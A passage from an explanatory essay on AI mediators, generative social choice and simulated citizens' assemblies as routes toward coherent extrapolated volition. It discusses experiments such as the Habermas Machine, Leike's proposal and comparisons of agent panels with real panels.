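3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on that participant's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to see.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
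6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the earlier winner, and the participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

People therefore vote on the statements they see, but predictions decide which statements reach them. The smaller model acts as a very simple simulated person, working from a paragraph or two. It gives each candidate a score, r, for how much the participant would agree with it. The researchers trained it on real rankings, using a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

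P(participant prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_x − r_y)).

If x scores one point more than y, the model expects the participant to prefer x about 73% of the time.

Many of the same researchers published a forerunner in 2022 that used predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. They tried several ways of combining these levels, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Suppose three people's predicted agreement is 7, 7 and 1 for one statement, and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. Comparing averages or lowest scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and people could gain influence by exaggerating. Rankings avoid these problems, but they do not record how strongly anyone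 feels, which Yudkowsky wanted CEV to take into account.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena discuss the voting age, and the system drafts four statements:

- **Lower:** the voting age should be 16.
- **Keep:** the voting age should stay at 18.
- **Trial:** 16-year-olds should vote in local elections first.
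- **Schools:** schools should prepare young people better for voting.

The smaller model predicts these rankings.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Lower | Schools | Trial | Keep |
| Tom | Keep | Schools | Trial | Lower |
| Lena | Trial | Schools | Lower | Keep |

Tom and Lena prefer Schools to Lower, Priya and Lena prefer it to Keep, and Priya and Tom prefer it to Trial. Schools wins every comparison by two votes to one, although it is nobody's first choice. It also leaves the question about the voting age unanswered.

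A single wrong prediction could have produced this result. If Priya would really rank Trial above Schools, Trial wins all three of its comparisons, and the group gets a statement with a definite policy.

If the comparisons form a loop, as in the Condorcet paradox, the Schulze method rates each chain of victories by its narrowest win. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16 candidates.

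### Comparison with human mediators

The research took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It used versions of Chinchilla, a language model far weaker than today's.

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and their co-authors recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay, but they were not professionals. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

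The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

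A 56% preference over amateurs is a modest advantage, and it does not establish how the system would compare with experienced mediators. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, because the system drafted statements in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques seem to have helped. In the three main experiments, which involved 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put effort into critiquing the first version, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system ignored them when writing some of the revised statements. Participants ranked revised statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

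### How far participants moved

Before and after each session, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "Taxes are too high" for every question. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60.

Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one member of a five-person group moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one such move in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

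In this experiment's control condition, another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their group agreement did not change. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from answering the same question twice or merely seeing other people's opinions. But the control groups did not write critiques, so some of the difference could come from the extra thinking and writing. Groups also converged in a similar way in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the Habermas Machine's, so the machine may not have been essential.

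The researchers took the second measurement at the end of the same session. Much of the change seen in America in One Room later faded, and these much shorter discussions might have had an even briefer effect.

### Majorities and minorities

A mediator could win high average approval by writing for the majority and ignoring everyone else. To check for this, the researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line running from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

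statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion.

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its weight in the initial statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements, its weight rose to 0.36. If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. Minority members apparently used their critiques to pull the text towards their side.

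The measure is fairly rough, because a text's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. It also measures only which side a statement favours, not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

Participants' own views shifted towards the majority overall, even though the revised text gave the minority more than its share. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Minority members may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or they may have given way when they learned they were outnumbered. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side did not shift further towards it, which is some evidence that simple repetition did not cause the shift.

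### The virtual citizens' assembly

The main experiments used volunteers from an online research platform. To test the system on a more representative group, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who together matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. They worked in small groups, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

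On five of the nine, separate groups tended to move in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two rows. Views on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could have been chance.

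As with repeated runs of a simulation, this convergence could reflect considered judgment or a bias in the model. The researchers tested for bias by checking whether groups that received more statements leaning towards "agree" also shifted further towards agreeing. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant. They therefore found no good evidence of bias, but the test could have missed a moderate effect.

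The assembly also left out the stages in which members of a normal citizens' assembly gather facts and question experts. Participants learned only what others in their group knew, and only through the system's summaries.

### Acceptable wording and shared judgment

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena all endorse the statement about schools. They agree on its wording, and perhaps all want better lessons, but Priya still wants the voting age to be 16 and Tom still wants it to be 18. They would agree on the voting age only if they gave the same answer when asked about it directly.

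In the *Science* paper, participants generally endorsed the group statements, but after the first main experiment, more than 60% of groups still did not have everyone on the same side of the question.

A survey after each round supports the same conclusion. Participants reported that their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. But in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Even if everyone who didn't report an unchanged view chose the group statement, in at least 26.9% of all cases participants reported no change and still preferred it. They may have liked a fuller and better-written version of their opinion, much as participants in the moral-graph trial may have liked their values cards.

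Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" for what a group accepts as a basis for further discussion, and they do not claim that endorsing a statement means agreeing with all of it. Someone may endorse a statement because it describes a disagreement fairly or because the process seemed fair. Finding common ground in this sense is a reasonable aim for a mediator, but it makes endorsement a poor measure of what people would want on reflection.

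The procedure includes a little of the reflection that extrapolation requires. Participants encounter other people's reasons and respond to them in their critiques, which is a small part of having "grown up farther together". But they think about each question for perhaps a quarter of an hour, and nobody supplies information or checks facts. If all five members of a group overestimate the crime rate, the system may help them agree on longer prison sentences that none of them would support if they knew the real rate.

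CEV concerns the agreement people would reach after learning and thinking much more, whereas a mediator model is used to find agreement almost immediately. Some groups that seem divided would agree if they were better informed. Other groups agree only because they share a mistake, and a good statement would make their agreement look more solid than it is.

### Several statements instead of one

A group that disagrees can instead publish several statements, each of which represents some of its members well. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this that gives a language model two kinds of task, called queries.

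A discriminative query predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. A generative query is a request for a new statement whose r-th highest rating in a group is as high as possible. In a group of 100, setting r to 100 maximizes the least satisfied member's rating, while setting r to 1 may produce a statement that pleases only one person.

To represent 100 people with five statements, the method sets r to 20. It generates a statement, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and removes them from the group. It repeats this with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

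If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, u_i(α) person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to person i. Each statement must represent an equal share of the people, and there must be no group S, alternative statement α and rating θ for which

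|S| ≥ n/k, and u_i(α) ≥ θ > u_i(ω(i)) for everyone in S.

In the example, the condition rules out any outcome in which 20 people would all have rated some other statement "excellent" but were each assigned something worse. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just a list of candidates. It does not ensure that everyone will be satisfied, since five people with an unusual view are too few to be guaranteed a statement of their own.

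### The abortion trial

Fish and colleagues tested the method in August 2024 with GPT-4o. They asked 100 Americans to explain their views on abortion, which took a median of 26 minutes, and to rate five example statements from 0 to 6. The model predicted a person's rating of a statement from their other answers with an average error of 0.93 points. When two people had rated the same statement differently, it correctly identified who had rated it higher 83% of the time. This is a good result for predicting individuals, and it probably helped that each person had just written at length on the same subject.

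GPT-4o was worse at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a separate clustering method to find the groups and had GPT-4o write a statement for each one.

Of the five final statements, three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. The table compares the results with those for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in one attempt after reading all the original answers.

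| | Fish and colleagues' method | One request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Statement captured the person's view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Statement captured it less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

A complaint needed 20 people to violate the representation condition, and none had that many, so both sets of statements passed this limited test. The researchers could check only the ten statements that people had rated, and they might have found larger groups with other statements.

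The high ratings are more impressive because they came from people who had not supplied the opinions behind the statements. But the statements GPT-4o wrote in response to a much simpler request were rated nearly as highly. Apparently, most people could find a good match among any five sensible statements that covered the main positions on abortion.

Fish and colleagues say the model extrapolates people's preferences, meaning that it predicts how people would rate statements they have not seen. In the terms used for extrapolated volition, this is only prediction, because the participants did not hear one another's reasons and the method doesn't estimate what they would think if they had. The method does improve on a single group statement by keeping disagreement visible.

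### When the model makes mistakes

The original guarantee fails if the model answers its queries imperfectly, as every real model does. The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows how much of the guarantee remains. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a view held by many people gets more words.

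Suppose 100 people share 100 words, so a group needs 20 members to claim a 20-word statement. Now suppose predicted ratings may be wrong by up to one level, and generated statements attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones would. The new guarantee then protects only groups of 25 or more, and only against being assigned statements more than two levels below what they could have had. In general, the tolerated gap is 2β + δ levels, and the group must be 1/(γμ) times as large. β is the largest error in predicted ratings, and δ, γ and μ measure how far generated statements fall short in quality, support and use of the available length.

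Nobody knows these error rates for a real group, so the result shows how the protection weakens but not how much protection a particular group has. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and comments from a public consultation. On a scale from 1 to 6, its average scores were between 3.39 and 3.87, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 for a single request to GPT-4o using the same texts. But GPT-4o also supplied the scores, because the researchers could not ask the people who wrote the texts. The scoring prompt was different from the one the system used to choose statements, and the two prompts' ratings had a fairly low correlation. This made the test more independent, but it also means at least one of the prompts was often wrong about what people wanted.

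In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of finding one statement for everybody. They use a condition that gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. Roughly, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer at least 70% of the possible alternatives to it. Their algorithm samples people and statements, instead of examining them all, to find a statement that very probably survives all such vetoes. So far they have tested it on synthetic preferences.

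*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness rule as the model writes, treating the choice of each word or part of a word as a group decision. The rule maximises the product of the members' utilities, which discourages leaving anyone out. For example, utilities of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while 9 and 1 have a product of 9.

These methods make it harder for a statement to neglect part of a group. But they take people's present preferences as given, so combining those preferences more fairly does not make them better considered.

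### Is it deliberation?

In *Towards Automating Deliberation*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. Participants write alone, never answer one another, and contribute only opinions and ratings of what the system writes. In his view, people who change their minds under these conditions are responding to a prediction of what they will accept, not to an argument from an equal.

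Palomo Hernández also objects to naming the system after Habermas. Habermas thought that people who deliberate should be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that any result must stay open to challenge. Palomo Hernández believes the system treats agreement as the purpose of discussion, so a group that discovers an irreconcilable conflict counts as having failed.

The developers address several of these points in their two publications, though not in a direct reply to him. They argue that in private mediation, which human mediators also use, people may be more honest because they are not trying to impress others, and confident speakers cannot dominate. A statement can also record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues regard the system's output as a proposal for people to criticise, revise or reject, not a binding decision. They accept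 that online mediation may do less than a meeting to build trust and empathy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, also accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation.

Some of Palomo Hernández's criticisms don't apply well to the published system. He describes its idea of fairness as utilitarian, but his evidence comes from the 2022 forerunner, which could add up levels of agreement. The published system uses rankings and gives everyone an equal vote. Its statements also included some of the participants' reasons, so people who changed their minds may have been responding to those reasons, even though a machine had reworded them.

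His point about the missing exchange is stronger. If Tom misunderstands Priya's argument, or knows a fact that would answer it, he can respond only in a critique, which the system may not use. Priya never gets to reply. People who grow up together influence one another partly through argument, example and friendship. The Habermas Machine allows a little argument but almost none of the other two.

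Aiming for agreement also affects the statements even when the system permits disagreement. The researchers trained the system's models on statements that people had rated highly and on participants' rankings, so a statement that exposes a painful conflict would have to be more popular than one that avoids it to be favored.

### Statements too vague to reject

Vague wording is more tempting in large groups, because almost any specific proposal will put somebody off. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, examines an experiment with Polis, the voting platform that Collective Constitutional AI used. In 2023 the platform's developers gave Anthropic's model Claude a summary of a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked it for new comments likely to win consensus.

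One of the statements conceded some disagreement, then continued, "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Others praised infrastructure, education and diversity in similar terms. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, warns that such statements may create "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it agrees but has nothing it could act on.

The residents had agreed on much more specific proposals. They voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it, and 606 to 25 that the city's utility company should offer internet service to homes. Both proposals had about 96% support, but the model replaced them with generalities. It also left out complaints about the influence of developers and the prices charged by cable companies.

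In this one experiment, an early version of Claude worked from a summary that had already lost most of the detail. The developers did not show the statements to residents, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them or found them empty. The developers had intended to let participants vote on machine-written comments as they would on anyone else's, and thought participants should know that a machine had written some of them. Connor notes that the Habermas Machine, unlike this experiment, has people check its output.

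Outside raters judged the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, so statements for a group of five need not be vague. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness might become a problem in much larger groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. People could inspect the result of every stage. But a view held by three people at each table might lose all 100 votes and never reach the second stage, even though 300 people hold it.

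Researchers could test for vagueness by including a deliberately empty statement, such as "We want a fair voting system that works for everyone", among the candidates. It would serve the same purpose as the no-change baseline for predictions of reflection. If participants endorsed the empty statement as strongly as the system's best one, their endorsement would reveal little about whether they agreed on substance. Researchers could also ask participants to apply a statement they had endorsed to specific proposals. Their answers should mostly match if they share a judgment, but differ about as much as before if they share only the wording.

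Evidence from real use is scarce. Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had not made the Habermas Machine available to the public and that only its designers had tested it. Connor reports that a civic association in a small Dutch city ran one trial of the ordinary version of Polis, which does not use a language model. The association could find no connection between the statements that the platform identified as consensus. It stopped using Polis, partly because of data protection concerns, and began building an alternative. Its leader told Connor that consensus requires "physical discussion".

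## Can a citizens' assembly be simulated?

A mediator model still needs people to write opinions and rank statements, which is impractical for a company with thousands of questions to settle. A simulated citizens' assembly replaces those people with simulated ones, who vote on a question, usually after discussing it. Researchers have built several versions since 2023. In the closest comparison with a real panel, most of the simulations started with the wrong balance of opinion and then moved in the wrong direction.

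### Leike's proposal

The idea of training such a simulation comes from *A proposal for importing society's values*, a March 2023 post by Jan Leike on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Its subtitle was "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, was concerned that technology companies were deciding largely by themselves how a chatbot should discuss abortion, or whether it should refuse to tell a racist joke. He proposed four steps.

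1. Collect value questions. Paid workers pick out chatbot conversations that involve controversial subjects, grey areas in the company's rules or disputed default behaviour.
2. Record people deliberating. Participants from varied backgrounds learn about a question with help from an AI assistant, discuss it and try to reach a decision. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
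3. Train a model to imitate them. Developers fine-tune a language model to reproduce each participant's contributions, given that person's background.
4. Simulate new deliberations. Copies of the model, each with a different background, discuss a new question, and the system combines their conclusions into one answer.

Leike wanted people to keep making the important decisions. But a real mini-public can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. A democratic process could write a constitution for an AI, but it could not judge every example that developers use to train the AI to follow it. He estimated that, at GPT-3.5's prices, one dollar would pay to simulate a deliberation that would take people tens of hours.

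Users could also inspect the process. Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that would let a user object to an answer and start a simulated mini-public. The user could read the whole discussion or join in. If the panel rejected ChatGPT's answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. Users could vary the make-up of the panel or the voting rule and see whether the result changed.

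One voting rule he considered, quadratic voting, would be easier to use in a simulation than in real life. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² of them. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. Unlike rankings, this records how strongly people feel. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but the designer of a simulation can prevent that.

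### Measures of success and known faults

Leike suggested three ways to measure success. Developers could test how well the model predicts the participants' recorded words, but he thought this would mostly reflect their phrasing. They could ask the participants how well the model represents their values and reasoning. Or they could compare the model's decisions with those of real mini-publics on the same questions, which he considered the closest to what matters but also the most expensive.

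His list of faults was longer. Most people would never take part, while those in the recordings would have an outsized influence. The method of combining views might largely determine the result. If a decision turned out badly, people could read the transcript and correct the system, but could hold nobody responsible. A democratic procedure can reach a foolish decision, and a language model may reproduce stereotypes from its training text. Finally, it was technically difficult to simulate people who learn about a new subject and change their minds.

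The last fault matters most for a step towards CEV, because people improve their views by learning and changing their minds. Leike also saw a longer-term problem in making simulated participants smarter without changing their values, since education often changes people's values. He proposed eventually replacing each participant with an AI much more intelligent than a human but closely aligned with that person. This would reduce aligning AI with a society to aligning one AI with one human, which is also an unsolved problem.

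### Keeping to present values

CEV would require simulated people whose views developed over time, as human views do through intellectual and moral progress. Leike chose instead to represent the values people hold now. When people's views changed, developers would record new deliberations and train the model again. He accepted that this would limit moral progress to human speed.

The advantage is that any lasting change in values has to occur in people before it can appear in the model. The model still extrapolates when it answers a question that no real panel has considered, because it predicts what people would conclude after learning and discussion that never took place. The distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, is fairly short, because the model imitates present-day people after a few hours of deliberation, not their distant future selves.

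New recordings may not be fully independent of the old ones. By the time developers make them, participants may have spent years talking to a chatbot whose answers came from the first set. If their views had moved towards the chatbot's, the new recordings would seem to confirm the first simulation.

### An assembly that never met

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the preferences of a simulated assembly to replace undesirable values they had found in language models. They did not record any real deliberation.

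For each question, they created six citizens, using US census data for details such as age, ethnicity, occupation, income and state, and randomly made each one a Democrat or a Republican. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, played the citizens. Each question offered two outcomes, and each citizen voted for the one they preferred. The outcomes in the wider project ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty.

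If p is the share of the six votes that went to the first outcome, the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose that outcome with the same probability. The training minimised

−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second),

where P is the probability the small model gives to each answer. This quantity is lowest when P(first) equals p. A second term in the training discouraged changes to the way the model processed ordinary text.

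The small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of 2,550 test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report a visible reduction in political bias and conclude that the training generalised well.

The test questions were new pairings of outcomes that had already appeared in training. The researchers built all 12,746 training and test questions from the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A model that had learned roughly how the assembly ranked those outcomes could easily answer a question about a new pair. Accuracy on the test questions therefore does not show that the model could predict the assembly's view of an outcome it had never seen.

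Six votes are also a noisy target. Suppose 60% of a very large simulated population would prefer the first outcome. A random sample of six would produce a majority for the second outcome about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time.

Despite its name, this assembly was closer to a very small opinion poll. The simulated citizens voted separately, without briefing or discussion, so nothing in the procedure improved their views. The 90.6% measures how well one Llama model learned to copy another. Mazeika and colleagues report no test of whether real people with the same profiles would vote the same way, or of what they would choose after deliberating.

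The simulated citizens can be expected to differ from real ones. Assigning parties at random breaks the links between party and characteristics such as ethnicity and state, and leaves out independents. The prompt also included the instructions "do not assume far left ideologies" for Democratic citizens and "do not assume moderate ideologies" for Republican citizens. Both would tend to move the votes to the right, which may explain some of the reduction in political bias.

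### Real raters chosen by lot

Developers can use the principle behind a mini-public without simulating anyone. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with chatbot replies that people from several countries had already rated. Such raters are usually volunteers who do not resemble the population, so the researchers corrected for this with a method called Democratic Preference Optimization.

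In the first version, the hard panel, a lottery selects 145 raters who match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. Developers train the model only on those raters' preferences. The second version, the soft panel, keeps every rater but gives each a weight equal to their chance of selection. For example, if a pool contains 80 younger and 20 older people and a panel of ten needs five of each, each younger person has a 1 in 16 chance of selection and each older person a 1 in 4 chance. An older rater therefore counts four times as much as a younger one.

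The two versions have a simple mathematical relationship. If k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the model's average training error on that rater's comparisons, then

expected error on a hard panel = (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ.

Soft-panel training minimises the right-hand side, so the soft panel represents the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn.

Sana and colleagues tested the trained models against a 75-clause constitution written with a representative sample of Americans. Models trained on the hard panel ranked first under all six ranking methods, and those trained on the soft panel always beat those trained on the unweighted ratings. The differences grew with model size, although the largest model had only eight billion parameters. Because the researchers trained on a single hard panel, the hard panel's lead over the soft panel may partly depend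 on which raters happened to be drawn. The panel matched American demographics but included people from other countries, so a rater elsewhere could fill a place meant for an American of the same age and religion.

The preferences came from real people, a clear advantage over a simulated assembly. But the raters reacted to chatbot replies and did not study an issue or discuss it with one another. The method changes how much weight each person's views get without changing the views themselves.

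### Digital representatives

The work closest to Leike's third step comes from a team that includes several of the Habermas Machine's developers. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual members of a group looking for a consensus statement. They define a good representative as a model that can replace the person and lead the group to an equivalent outcome.

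This definition sensibly ignores differences in wording, but a single outcome can hide a serious misrepresentation. In the earlier example about the voting age, Priya most wanted to lower it, and the group ended up with a statement about schools. A representative that ranked the schools statement first and Priya's real favourite last would have produced the same result. Such errors would show up only across many groups and questions.

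A digital representative that takes part in a discussion also has to respond to other people as the person it represents would. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that current models have not been shown to do this well enough to serve as representatives, and that proposals for digital representatives assume they can.

### Reporting disagreement

Some scholars of deliberation have a more modest use for simulated discussions, which is to support human assemblies rather than replace them. A trainee facilitator, for example, could interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the characters react, and try again with a different approach. This use requires believable characters, but not accurate predictions of what any particular public would decide.

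*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows policymakers where the people affected by a policy might disagree. It works in three main stages.

1. A language model chooses the stakeholders and gives each a demographic identity and a system of values. Users can also choose these themselves.
2. The simulated stakeholders make proposals and object to one another's arguments. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it succeeds if nobody answers it. The program uses the resulting network of arguments to work out which proposals survive.
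3. The system reports on the proposals using several ethical traditions and measures, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

If the stakeholders do not converge, the report presents their disagreement as a result. This avoids the vague consensus that a mediator model might produce, but the simulated disagreement may not resemble a real one. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note that later stages cannot recover a voice that the first stage left out. An argument may also lose because the model defending it failed to produce a good reply. The researchers warn that the results are not consultations with the population and say that experts should interpret them.

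KITA AI can rerun past policy debates, with web searches limited to material from before each debate ended. A language model may still remember the outcome from its training, so another mode changes the scenario and checks whether the proposals change accordingly. The researchers do not report how often either test succeeded. Success would also be hard to interpret, because the outcome of a policy debate depends on bargaining and power as well as considered judgment.

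### Comparisons with real panels

The South Korean study by Jang and colleagues comes closest to the comparison that Leike thought most important. Each of its 498 agents had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read summaries of both sides, and then debated in groups of six. In a second condition, the same agents wrote monologues without seeing what the others wrote.

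The table shows what share of those who took a side favoured resuming construction of the two reactors, for the real panel and two of the six models.

| | At the start | After reading | After deliberation | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Support in the real panel had risen by about two points after the reading stage, but it had fallen in five of the six models. Among the Qwen-3.8-flash agents it had fallen by 28 points. That left them only about two points from the real panel, but the close match is not a success, because their support had moved in the opposite direction.

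Across the six models, the final shares after monologues were within nine points of those after debates, which suggests that the agents were not really persuading one another. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its position and varied the supposed source. Fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When the prompt presented it as the agent's own previous statement, 81–93% changed sides.

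These agents had only five facts about each person, and their short debates replaced a three-day session with expert presentations and moderators. The results are therefore strong evidence against simulating an assembly from brief profiles, but weaker evidence against Leike's full design, in which developers would use much richer backgrounds and train the model on recorded deliberations.

Flechtner compared groups of five agents, using models from late 2025, with surveys of real participants in citizens' assemblies on 12 subjects. One measure was the average distance between members' answers. For real participants, it started at 18.8 and fell by 1.2. For the agents, it started at about 6.5 and rose slightly. Most of the agent groups consisted of copies of one model with identical instructions, so their lack of diversity is unsurprising.

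A smaller trial gave the agents different views, based on five clusters of real participants' answers. Their starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. Some of this excess may be because each simulated group had one agent per cluster, which gave rare views as much weight as common ones. In one assembly, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people.

The trial also measured whether people's reasons fitted their conclusions, using the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are, ρ(C), and how similar their rankings are, ρ(P). The index is

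DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|,

averaged over all pairs. If two people's considerations have a correlation of 0.6 and their policy rankings 0.5, their score is 0.8. If the rankings have a correlation of only 0.1, the score is 0. Two people can disagree about everything and still score 1, provided they disagree as much about the considerations as about the policies.

Real assemblies raised the index by an average of 0.099, while the agents with assigned views showed no significant change. In the real assemblies on the same subjects, people's policy rankings converged more than their considerations did, whereas the agents' considerations converged but their policy rankings hardly moved. The trial covered only 60 discussions, on three subjects with two models, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

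### What a validation would need

A convincing test would begin before a real assembly met. Researchers would collect each participant's background and first answers, run the simulation with the same briefing materials, and publish its predictions in advance. Otherwise a model might reproduce the result from its training data. In the South Korean study, all six models correctly named the real panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked them directly. The simulation was still inaccurate, but this recall would have made an accurate one hard to trust.

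The main score should be whether the simulation predicts the direction of each change. Suppose an assembly considers 20 proposals, and opinion clearly moves on 12 of them compared with a control group. Someone guessing at random would get six directions right on average, and at least nine right about 7% of the time. Ten or more would be better evidence, since guessing would achieve that only about 2% of the time. The other eight proposals would show whether the simulation predicts changes that do not occur. One event can supply many such tests, as America in One Room did with its 47 proposals. However, opinions on related proposals often move together, so the tests are not fully independent.

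Researchers should compare the simulation with simpler methods of prediction. They could run the monologues, or ask the model directly which way the panel will move. If the direct question works as well, simulating the discussion does not improve accuracy. They could also shuffle the participants' backgrounds. If the predictions for individuals are just as good afterwards, the model is not using the background information.

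Real panels differ from one another, so a second real panel on the same question would show how much accuracy anyone could reasonably expect from a simulation. Developers could then keep checking a random sample of simulated decisions against real panels, as Leike recommended. If real panels agreed with 18 of 20 simulated decisions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. At hundreds of thousands of dollars per panel, even that rough estimate would cost several million.

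## How much of the answer is the model's own morality?

In the South Korean comparison, agents with hundreds of different backgrounds mostly ended up on one side of the nuclear question, while the real panel ended up on the other. The agents may have been expressing the model prior, which is the moral answer a model tends to give when it has no information about the person it represents. When a model has too little information about someone, it falls back on the prior, and readers can't tell from the answer which views are the person's and which are the model's.

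### A formula for substitution

A simple formula illustrates the problem:

answer = w × evidence about the person + (1 − w) × model prior.

The weight w runs from 0, where the personal data has no effect, to 1, where the prior has none. Models don't literally calculate this formula, but it is useful for designing tests.

Suppose Maya rates the acceptability of buying cheap chicken 8 out of 10, her neighbour Omar rates it 4, and a model with no information about anyone rates it 3. The table shows what the model would answer for each of them given a long, relevant interview (w = 0.9) or only a few demographic facts (w = 0.2).

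| | Maya (really 8) | Omar (really 4) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, w = 0.9 | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Barely known, w = 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

With little information, the model's estimate is off by four points for Maya but by less than one for Omar, because Omar's own answer happens to be close to the model's. So an accurate estimate doesn't prove that the model used the person's data. The model may also have plenty of data about a person on one question and little on another. An interview about Maya's politics, for example, may contain nothing about how she treats animals.

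The last column matters most for coherent extrapolated volition. The real gap of four points shrinks to 0.8, so people the model has little information about seem to agree far more than they do. An AI that looked for shared wishes among thousands of such simulations would find plenty of agreement, but much of it would come from the model rather than from the people being simulated.

### Why a wiser self is harder to check

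Asking Maya can reveal a mistake about her present view, but not a mistake about what she would think after reflection, because that answer is supposed to differ from the one she gives now.

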